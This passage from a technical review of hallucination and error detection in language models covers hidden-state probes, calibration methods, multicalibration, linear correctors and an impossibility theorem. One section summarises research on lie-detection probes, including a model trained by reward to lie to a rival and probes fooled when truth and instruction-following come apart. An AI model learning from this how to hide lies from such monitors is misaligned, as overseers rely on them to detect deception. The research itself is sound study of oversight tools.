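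Outside labels remove the circularity of pseudo-labels, but the probe's input still comes from the model.

Let T be the text of a question and its answer, h = f(T) the hidden state the network computes from it, and s = g(h) the probe's score. If two texts have the same hidden state, they have the same score, whatever g is. Letting the probe read the answer as well doesn't help if the two answers are the same. Suppose a network gives the same embedding to questions about where two people with similar names were born, and answers "Lyon" to both, but only one of them was born there. Any threshold on s accepts both answers or rejects both. More labels can improve g, but they can't help it distinguish these two cases because they don't change f.

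The general form of this limit is the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If Y is whether the answer is correct, then

I(Y; s) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

Each step of processing can lose information about correctness but can't create any. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that, for long pieces of reasoning, a probe on the hidden states can be no stronger than the best possible probe on the text so far, because the text determines the hidden states.

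In an invented case, a model gives 400 answers of four kinds, and the network has only three embeddings for them.

| Kind of answer | Number | Correct? | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Yes | h₁ |
| 2 | 100 | Yes | h₂ |
| 3 | 100 | No | h₂ |
| 4 | 100 | No | h₃ |

Half the answers are right, so each carries 1 bit of uncertainty. The text would remove all of it. The embedding removes it for kinds 1 and 4 but leaves kinds 2 and 3 at even odds, so it provides 0.5 bits on average. The best possible probe ranks h₁ above h₂ and h₂ above h₃. In the four comparisons between a right kind and a wrong kind, it ranks the right kind higher three times and ties once, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. A user who wants to keep all the right answers must also accept kind 3, and so misses half of the wrong answers. Only another input could improve these figures, such as the original text, a reference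 document or another model's hidden states.

Despite the inequality, a small probe on hidden states can beat a small classifier on text. Extracting the information from the text may take a great deal of knowledge and computation, and the network has already done part of that work.

Real networks also rarely produce exactly the same 4,096 numbers for two different inputs. In practice, though, the embeddings of right and wrong answers can be so close together, or so mixed, that a boundary fitted to some of them fails on new ones. A poor result could therefore mean either that the information is missing or that the probe failed to find it.

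### Feature collapse in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers provided an early example of embeddings that lose information needed to check a model's predictions. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which a network turns a picture into an embedding and a Gaussian process makes the prediction. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that can become less certain as an input gets further from the training examples, so it should be less certain about unfamiliar pictures. But it measures distance between embeddings, so if the network places an unfamiliar picture where the familiar ones are, a problem called feature collapse, the system is confident about that picture.

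Training a classifier does little to prevent collapse. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can discard any features that don't help with that, including those that would show a picture contains neither. In these systems, training even encouraged collapse, because one term of the objective improved as the embeddings of different training pictures became more aligned.

The proposed remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which ties distances between embeddings to distances between inputs:

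a · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b · ‖x − x′‖, with a > 0

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart in the embedding, and the upper bound stops a small change in the picture from moving the embedding a long way. A builder can approximate both bounds by penalising the network for being too sensitive or too insensitive to its input. Another method, which takes less computation, is to limit how much each layer can stretch distances and add each layer's input back to its output. Reversible layers can guarantee the bounds, but they use much more memory.

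Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested whether their systems could distinguish photographs of house numbers from pictures of the animals and vehicles they were trained on. One system's AUROC was 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it, and another's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained versions also used a different network design, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. Accuracy did not reveal the collapse, since the version with an AUROC of 0.498 still classified 93.6% of familiar pictures correctly.

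In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) distinguish methods that constrain distance from methods that make the embedding keep more information, for example by requiring that a second network can reconstruct the image from it. They found that these methods were good at detecting unfamiliar images but poorly calibrated when familiar kinds of image gradually changed. Recognising an unusual input is evidently not enough to tell whether the answer is wrong. A language model can also have misconceptions about very familiar subjects, where distance from the training data would give no warning.

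### Errors that resemble correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors of this kind. A model with no information about an obscure person may name any plausible city as her birthplace. A model trained on text where Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" may give Chicago as his birthplace, drawing on a real association much as it does when it recalls a fact.

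The experiment used 12,293 factual queries built from Wikidata, a public database. Each was an unfinished sentence about a subject, and the model's most likely completion counted as its answer. To measure how much an answer depended on the subject, Cheang and colleagues ran the model again with attention from the subject's name blocked. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They then compared the probabilities for the next token before blocking (P) and after it (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

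JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, is 0 if blocking changes nothing and grows with the size of the change. Wrong answers count as "associated hallucinations" if their KL exceeds the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated hallucinations" otherwise. Llama 3 8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

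Associated errors made up only about 16% of all errors, but they were more common for popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. They were 1% of answers about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views. For the subjects with the most page views, 14% of answers were associated errors, 34% were unassociated errors, and 52% were correct.

For each type of error, Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. Three of the detectors were probes on internal signals, and the others used the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject. The table shows the AUROC.

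| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

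Training on a mixture of both types didn't solve the problem. It also reduced the AUROC on unassociated errors in Llama from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

Training the model to refuse had a similar result. After training to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others, Llama refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. But it refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

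The way Cheang and colleagues labelled the errors explains part of this contrast. They labelled an error associated if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer does, and unassociated otherwise. A detector that measured only this dependence would tend to do well on unassociated errors and badly on associated ones, even if the internal states also contained a clear sign of falsehood that the detector didn't use.

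Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity in attention follows from the labelling. As independent evidence, they report that corrupting the hidden states of the subject or the last token also affects associated errors and correct answers alike. The subject result is not fully independent of the attention result, because the subject's states can influence the prediction only through attention. Applying the same threshold to the correct answers would be fairer, because it would compare strongly associated errors with strongly associated facts.

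But the labelling doesn't dictate the 0.69, because that probe was trained specifically on associated errors, with outside labels, and could have used any other sign of falsehood in the hidden state. It found some signal, but not enough to rely on. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is true. That seems about right for the detectors they tested, but their results don't rule out a better detector using the same states.

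### Correctness or the model's opinion

When a probe succeeds, its accuracy alone doesn't show what it has learned. A model's right answers tend to be ones it represents as true, to come on easier questions and to differ in style from its wrong answers. A probe trained to predict correctness may learn any of these patterns. All of them help on ordinary test questions, but the first is misleading for a stable error, where the model represents a wrong answer as true.

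Suppose a model gives 100 answers and then says whether it endorses each one:

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A: 45 | B: 5 |
| Wrong | C: 5 | D: 45 |

A probe that reads only the model's opinion, with a score of 1 for endorsed answers and 0 for rejected ones, has an AUROC of 0.90 for correctness. But on the ten answers in cells B and C, where opinion and correctness disagree, its AUROC is 0. A probe that read correctness would have an AUROC of 1 on the same ten answers. Comparing B with C is therefore the decisive test of whether a probe reads opinion or correctness, because the two agree in the other cells.

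Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, ran this test on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed them. Only pairs where the model was confident about both answers were kept. Lu took the hidden states from the end of each answer, before the request for a judgement.

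A direction that Lu fitted only to correctness labels tracked whether the model endorsed an answer more than whether the answer was right. When fitted on one subject and applied to the other, the direction ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected more often than not, in all eight combinations of model and subject. The probability of ranking the wrong answer higher ranged from 0.57 to 0.87, and it should be below 0.5 for a probe that tracks correctness.

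Lu also separated the two influences, using the average hidden state μ of each cell:

opinion direction = ½ [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness direction = ½ [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The two directions add up to μ_A − μ_D, the difference you would find if you looked only at cases where opinion and correctness agree. On the conflicting answers in the other subject, the opinion direction predicted endorsement with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, worse than chance every time. Even on new questions from its own subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases. Adjusting for the answer's likelihood and length did not change the general pattern.

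This is strong evidence that a probe trained on correctness labels doesn't necessarily track correctness. However, Lu tested simple differences between averages, and a more flexible classifier, or one trained on many conflicting cases, might do better. The selection also excluded questions that the model got wrong all eight times, which is where most stable errors would be, though there is no obvious reason to expect a probe that follows the model's opinion to do better on those.

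### Correctness or the expected answer

A related confusion affects probes that look for lies. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. For allies, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are always the same. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies therefore has identical labels for both, and nothing in its training can settle which one it has learned. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so

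AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with rewards until it gave a false answer in every test conversation with a rival. The probe fitted on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, but a probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states. Someone who saw only the first result and took that probe for a truth probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

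The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so separating the labels may not explain the whole gain. Because the bit appears explicitly in the prompt, the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. When a model had to work out the bit from a comparison, a probe could still recover it, but only in deeper layers, and none of the models that worked it out lied reliably.

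Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem, because a test set from the same source as the training data has the same ambiguity, however large it is. With one version of the prompt, two probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to existing probes, using tests in which the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted the beliefs of a character the model was playing, or broke an instruction. In one test of the last kind, the model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices were (13) and [11]. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on such questions, apparently because they had learned to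 recognise whether the model had followed instructions. The exception scored 0.956 but got the test of the character's beliefs entirely backwards.

They trained their own probe partly on questions where the model was instructed to answer falsely, so true answers were not always the obedient ones. The probe scored 1.000 on all three tests, and 0.976 at separating true from false answers when the model was playing characters such as a flat-earther. But passing the known tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will work with the characters, since an earlier probe on another model was nearly perfect on all three and scored 0.171 there.

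Von Klinski and colleagues' probe has a more basic limitation for checking answers. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says by default, and they removed questions that the model normally gets wrong. The probe can reveal that a model is saying something it would usually deny, but a stable error doesn't count as a lie under this definition because the model usually says it.

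### Difficulty and the visible text

A probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions. This is somewhat useful because errors are more common on hard questions, but it doesn't help decide which of two answers to the same question is right. Kirin tested for this effect with logic puzzles and a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

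On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, Kirin used a baseline that combined the token probabilities with six facts about each question, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its score to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the increase just included zero. The baseline had an unfair advantage because one of the six facts was which option was correct, but its score shows how well a probe could do without detecting any particular mistake.

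Difficulty can't explain a difference between two answers to the same question. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, so it had learned a modest amount beyond difficulty. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did about as well, at 75%. In most pairs, the model had reached its wrong answer sooner than its right one. A larger analysis found that the probe chose correctly in 76% of such pairs and 52% of the others. The probe was probably detecting signs of how soon the model reached its answer, which were also visible in the text. On school mathematics, the same test gave 53%, which is too close to chance to be conclusive.

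Subhnil and colleagues also found that the text explained most of a probe's success. They trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as the models worked on hard mathematics problems. It had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often it mentioned checking or going back, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided in advance to count only an advantage of at least 0.05 as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states, and neither advantage was that large. Adding the probe's score to the text features did improve the prediction, so the two were not completely redundant.

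More worryingly, the probe was worst at detecting the errors that trying again was least likely to fix. Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue each failed solution many times from various points and counted how often it reached the right answer. Some problems seemed beyond the model, with success rates of 10% or less even from the beginning. Other solutions could have succeeded until one particular step ruined them. The rest were near misses, where a fresh continuation from late in the solution could still succeed. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe on the larger model failed to flag 47% of the near misses, but 81% of the solutions ruined by one step and nearly the same share of errors on problems that seemed beyond the model.

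When comparing a solution ruined by one step with a near miss, the original probe scored the ruined one higher 76% of the time. Another probe used the same hidden states but was trained to predict the success rates of the continuations. It scored the ruined solution higher only 40% of the time, so this pattern is not a limit of the embedding. The probes differed in several other ways, so the change of labels may not be the whole reason. Still, a builder who cares about persistent errors has some reason to train on labels that identify them, instead of on final answers alone.

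### Do truth probes carry over to new tasks?

Labels are expensive, so builders would like to fit a probe on one task and use it on others. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Some have found truth directions that carry over to new topics and even to strategic deception. Others have found that the directions for different tasks are almost at right angles, and concluded that models represent several separate notions of truth.

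Poulis and colleagues show that whether a probe seems to detect truth can depend on which layer it is trained on. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to simple statements about cities was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But at layers 4 to 10, its AUROC was close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". It may have learned whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth only when the sentence has no "not". In the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement.

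Harder tasks caused failures at every stage. A probe fitted to statements that count the cities in a list of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted to the longer lists reached 0.82. The embeddings therefore contained the information, but the first probe's direction didn't capture it. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also turned the probe's direction almost at right angles to the original. But such instructions helped probes fitted to two-step arithmetic work on simple facts, raising their average AUROC there to 0.96.

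Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that both camps can be right. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and truth may affect many of them, some in every task and others in only one. Fitting a probe to a single task doesn't favor the general ones. A probe that relies on a direction specific to its task will fail on other tasks even when a general direction exists, so failed transfer doesn't show that there is none.

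Their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B support this. Probes fitted to any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others but were close to chance on two kinds of lie. In one, the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user had asked the model to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. A single probe trained on all the domains still worked well on all of them. After removing the shared directions, Ying and colleagues still found directions that worked in one domain and were near chance in the rest.

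The evidence that general and specific directions coexist seems strong, but it is of limited help to someone building a detector, because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain where it succeeded. Leaving one domain out of training and testing on it would be closer to real use, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a broadly trained detector. Wide transfer also doesn't show that a direction represents truth. In Lu's experiments, the direction that transferred best represented the model's opinion. Ying and colleagues identified lies told to please the user by a change from the model's own first answer, so that part of their data can't be used to distinguish a truth probe from an opinion probe.

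They did find a measure that predicts transfer remarkably well. For a probe with weights w_A from one domain and a probe with weights w_B from another, it is

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. This compares the two directions while giving little weight to dimensions in which the hidden states barely vary. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the probes. But computing it requires w_B, a probe already fitted to the new domain, and fitting that probe takes labels from there. Anyone who has those labels can test the old probe on them directly.

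## Correcting the model's confidence with labelled examples

A builder who has labels from a new domain can keep the existing score and use the labels only to decide what confidence each of its values should correspond to. Researchers call this post-hoc calibration, because it happens after training and leaves the model unchanged. It takes fewer resources than training a new probe and works with any score, including a probe's output, P(True) or the model's stated confidence.

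### Three ways to rescale a score

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. On pictures from 100 categories, an old 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network's average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that even after a network classifies almost all its training pictures correctly, it can still improve its training objective by becoming more confident.

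The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable number, T. A classifier computes a raw score z_k, called a logit, for each possible answer k, and the probabilities become

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all answers j

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. The same formula controls how randomly a language model picks its next token, but in that case people usually set T by hand. To calibrate a model, the builder finds the T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels on a set of examples the model was not trained on.

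Some language models state a confidence s but reveal no logits. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) handles this by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two possible answers, which gives

s_T = σ((1/T) · log(s / (1 − s)))

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In effect, the odds s/(1 − s) are raised to the power 1/T.

Platt scaling adds a second parameter to temperature scaling. It turns the logit z of a single score into the confidence σ(a · z + b), where a replaces 1/T and b shifts every logit by the same amount. Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It finds the non-decreasing function f that minimises Σ (f(s_i) − y_i)², where y_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

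Suppose a labelled set contains 300 answers with a stated confidence of 80%, of which 200 are right, and 400 with a stated confidence of 90%, of which 300 are right. The model is overconfident at both levels. Temperature scaling with T = 2 corrects both by taking the square root of the odds. At 80%, the odds fall from 4 to 2, which gives 67%, and at 90% they fall from 9 to 3, which gives 75%. Platt scaling finds the same solution, with a = ½ and b = 0, and isotonic regression takes the two accuracies directly from the data. If the set also contained 100 answers at 95%, of which only 70 were right, isotonic regression couldn't give them a lower confidence than the answers at 90%, so it would merge the two groups and assign 370/500 = 74% to both.

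Fitting a single number takes few labels, though researchers often use many. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, fitted temperature scaling and isotonic regression on 15,000 examples from one multilingual benchmark and 12,000 from another. Very small sets can cause problems. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain that if the model's top answer happens to be right on every labelled example, the best-fitting T is zero, which makes the model completely certain of every answer it gives.

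Pseudo-labels would always cause this failure. If a builder marks the model's most likely answer to each question as correct, the model scores as right on every example, and the fit pushes T towards zero.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Language models need this kind of correction. Mattei and Loureiro report that they are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both make their calibration worse. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled the saved logits for "Yes" and "No" from language models that had judged whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures reduced the calibration error of an overconfident 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and made less difference to a larger Qwen model. The AUROC hardly changed for either model, and rescaling corrected none of the wrong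 answers.

This is because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank right answers against wrong ones, and an increasing function f keeps every such pair in the same order. A stable error that ranked above most right answers therefore still does, whatever its new confidence. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses a pair. Any threshold on the new score accepts exactly the answers that some threshold on the old score would have accepted. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* concludes that better calibration doesn't necessarily improve selective answering, and that improving the ranking is what matters.

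The argument applies to a single score. When a question has three or more options, temperature scaling keeps the order of the options but can change how questions rank by the probability of their top answer. Suppose the probabilities are 57%, 21.5% and 21.5% for one question and 51%, 49% and 0% for another. With T = 2, the first question's top answer falls to 45%, while the second's stays at about 51%. The two questions swap places because the remaining probability was spread differently over the other options, not because the labels identified either answer as wrong.

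### A group that the score hides

In an invented example, a model answers 400 labelled questions about medical guidelines, always with 90% confidence. Of these, 300 concern guidelines that have not changed since the model was trained, and it gets 285 (95%) right. The other 100 concern guidelines that have changed since then, and it gets 35 right. Overall, it gets 320 (80%) right.

Temperature scaling with T ≈ 1.58 lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 80%, which is correct on average but 15 percentage points too low for unchanged guidelines and 45 points too high for revised ones. The table includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

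| Confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.170 | 0.50 |
| 80% for every answer | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 95% or 35%, depending on the group | 0.093 | 0.85 |

The revised guidelines account for 65 of the 80 errors. A user who knew which answers concerned the revised guidelines could withhold those answers and reduce the risk from 20% to 5%.

The mix of questions can also change. If medical bodies keep revising their guidelines until half the questions concern revised ones, accuracy falls to ½ × 95% + ½ × 35% = 65%, but the confidence stays at 80% because neither the model nor the calibration has changed. This breaks the assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that the labelled examples and the later questions come from the same distribution. Language models often strain that assumption because people use one model for many kinds of task. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature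 Scaling* (2026) describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset and argues that each dataset needs its own. In the guideline example, separate confidences of 35% for questions about revised guidelines and 95% for the rest would have stayed correct, since accuracy within each group did not change.

### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires confidence to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Among a group's answers with confidence v, the share that are right should be close to v. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. These errors can cancel out, making the model look well calibrated on average.

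A common algorithm looks at every combination of a group and a confidence level, and computes

(share of all answers in this combination) × (confidence − accuracy)²

It finds the combination with the largest value, replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until all the values are small. Each replacement lowers the Brier score by exactly that combination's value. In the guideline example, where the confidence starts at 80% for everyone, the value is ¼ × 0.45² = 0.051 for revised guidelines and ¾ × 0.15² = 0.017 for unchanged ones. Correcting both lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.093.

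Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a hidden group of Qwen3-8B answers whose confidence scores were too high, even though the scores had already been multicalibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the rest. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

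They picked this small example to illustrate the problem. The larger group has 53 answers and the smaller one has 34, as calculated from the percentages. Their results on four question-answering benchmarks are stronger evidence. A language model sorted the answers into groups by reading the reasoning and answering questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table gives the Brier scores on new questions.

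| Calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from calibration itself. Grouping by reasoning helped more than grouping by topic on three of the benchmarks, perhaps because the same signs of doubt accompany errors in many subjects.

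Finer groups need more labels. If every possible answer had its own group, multicalibration would produce the best possible predictions, but someone would have to label examples of every answer. Even in a group of 34 answers, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about 17 percentage points in either direction.

A more basic limit is that the system must be able to tell which groups a new answer belongs to. Fedorova and colleagues determine this from the question and the model's reasoning. In the guideline example, neither would show that a guideline had changed after training, because the model would reason about the old version as before. Groups defined by the hidden state have the same limit as a probe. If the model's hidden state doesn't distinguish revised guidelines from unchanged ones, multicalibration can at best assign both a confidence of 80%, their average accuracy. A dated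 list of revisions would solve the problem by supplying the missing feature from outside the model.

In an experiment in *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the choice of representation affected how well a linear probe flagged answers that needed correction. The researchers varied only the model that embedded each question and answer. With the largest of three Qwen3 models, which has 4 billion parameters, the probe missed the smallest share of corrections on all four datasets. On two of them, the amount of correction was essentially the same for all three models, so the gain came from ranking the answers better, not from flagging more of them.

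### Correctors for labelled errors

The mathematicians Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin and their colleagues have used labels to repair a system's known mistakes. According to *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, a corrector should be simple, leave the system's working skills intact, learn without long training, and allow new fixes that don't undo earlier ones. One part of the corrector recognises situations with a high risk of error, and another replaces the system's decision there. The corrected system can later get a second corrector for the remaining errors.

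To recognise an error, the corrector makes a linear cut through the space of the system's signals. The builder first centres the signals and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. If x is the signal that accompanied a known error, the corrector intervenes for any signal y with

x · y > α (x · x)

where α is a threshold between ½ and 1. The danger is that this also catches signals from correct decisions. For any given y, however, the errors x that would catch it all lie in a ball of radius 1/(2α) or less. If all signals lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the smaller ball takes up at most (1/(2α))ⁿ of the volume, which is tiny when n is large. It follows that if x is a random point in the unit ball and there are fewer than θ(2α)ⁿ correct signals, the cut avoids all of them with a probability above 1 − θ.

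With α = 0.8 and θ = 0.01, the theorem covers more than two billion billion correct signals in 100 dimensions, but only one in 10 dimensions. The guarantee therefore depends on the data being truly high-dimensional. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* extends it to many other distributions, as long as the signals don't concentrate in regions of very small volume. Data can have many coordinates and still vary mostly along a few directions. In a later experiment by Tyukin and colleagues, 14 directions accounted for 99.87% of the variation in a 512-number embedding of correctly classified pictures. With the same α and θ, the theorem covers seven correct signals in 14 dimensions.

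The theorem also applies only to known errors. A cut that almost never catches a correct decision will, for the same reason, rarely catch a new error unless that error lies close to the known one. A stable error also may not behave like a random point, because Cheang and colleagues found that some wrong answers have hidden states much like those of correct recall.

Early experiments are consistent with this. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) reports that single-neuron correctors fixed more than ten independent mistakes without harming existing skills. In *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), a single linear cut removed several false alarms, but performance worsened as the number of errors to remove grew.

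Tyukin and colleagues later developed a guarantee that does cover new errors and makes no assumption about dimension. For each label that a classifier can give, their corrector reduces the embedding to one number and compares the M cases where that label is known to be wrong. It sets a threshold that rejects a chosen share Δ of them. For a new error with the same label,

P(reject | wrong) ≥ (Δ − ε) · (1 − 2 · exp(−2Mε²))

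for any ε between 0 and Δ, and the builder can use whichever ε gives the best bound. Here ε is an allowance for the difference between the labelled errors and errors in general, and the second factor comes from a bound on how often that allowance is large enough. With Δ = 0.95, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% takes about 1,450 labelled errors for that one label. A similar formula gives a minimum probability of accepting right decisions.

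Both guarantees assume that the labelled examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases. The examples must also not have been used to choose the classifier, its features, or the rule that reduces the embedding to one number. Tyukin and colleagues could not meet the condition on the rule in their own test, which involved identifying five forms of Roman pottery from photographs of broken pieces. They had so few labelled pieces that they used the same ones to choose the rule and set the threshold.

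On new pieces, the classifier alone was right about 42% of the time. The corrector accepted only 18% of the classifier's decisions, and 69% of those were right. For two of the five forms, the miss rates were 58% and 73%, above the guaranteed maximums of 39% and 46%. The researchers attribute this to the small number of errors in the test, 12 for the first form and 15 for the second. That may well explain the 58%. But if the second form's true miss rate were 46%, 11 or more misses out of 15 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so reusing the labels may have contributed.

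### Are true statements enough?

Every method so far needs examples of wrong answers as well as right ones. True statements are easier to collect, since textbooks and encyclopedias are full of them, but the theorem by Karbasi and colleagues mentioned at the start shows that a detector cannot, in general, learn from those alone.

Their detector receives true statements one at a time and must decide whether the model produces any false ones. It has a list of possible worlds, each a set of the statements true in it, but isn't given which one is the real world, K. The statements in K may arrive in any order and with repeats, as long as each one eventually appears. The detector guesses after every statement and succeeds if its guesses are right from some point onwards, though it gets no signal when it reaches that point.

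A classic example from the study of language learning, due to E. Mark Gold, shows how this can be impossible. Let the statements be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The possible worlds are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus one world in which every number is true. The model produces every number. An opponent now chooses the order in which the detector sees the true statements:

1. The opponent shows the number 1 repeatedly. If the real world is {1}, the model produces falsehoods, so a successful detector must eventually report this.
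2. As soon as it does, the opponent shows the number 2 repeatedly. The real world could now be {1, 2}, so the detector must again report falsehoods at some point.
3. The opponent continues in the same way with 3, 4 and every later number.

Every number eventually appears, so this sequence is valid for the world in which all numbers are true. The model never produces a falsehood in that world, but the detector reports falsehoods infinitely many times and so never settles on the right answer.

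The general proof shows that detecting falsehoods is as hard as identifying K. Anyone who can identify K can detect falsehoods by comparing the model's statements with it. Conversely, suppose a detector exists. The true statements gradually rule out every candidate world that lacks one of them, but not worlds that contain all of them plus some false ones. The detector rules out those worlds when it is given each candidate as if it were a model's output. The first world on the list to pass both tests is eventually K.

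If the sequence also includes every false statement, marked as false, the task becomes easy. The detector checks the statements marked false until it finds one that the model produces. If the model produces any falsehood, the detector will eventually find one.

This strategy is far from a practical detector. It looks statements up without learning what false ones have in common, but a useful check has to judge answers that nobody has labelled. It also judges only the model as a whole. Every current language model produces some falsehoods, so users need to know whether a particular answer is true. The impossibility result depends on having infinitely many possible worlds, because with a finite list, true statements alone would eventually be enough for detection.

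The theorem also assumes that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens if some are wrong, but wrong labels would be a serious problem for their own strategy. If one true statement were labelled false and the model produced it, the detector would forever report that the model produces falsehoods. If the labels were pseudo-labels that counted the model's stable errors as true, the detector would never report those errors.

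### Labels written by another model

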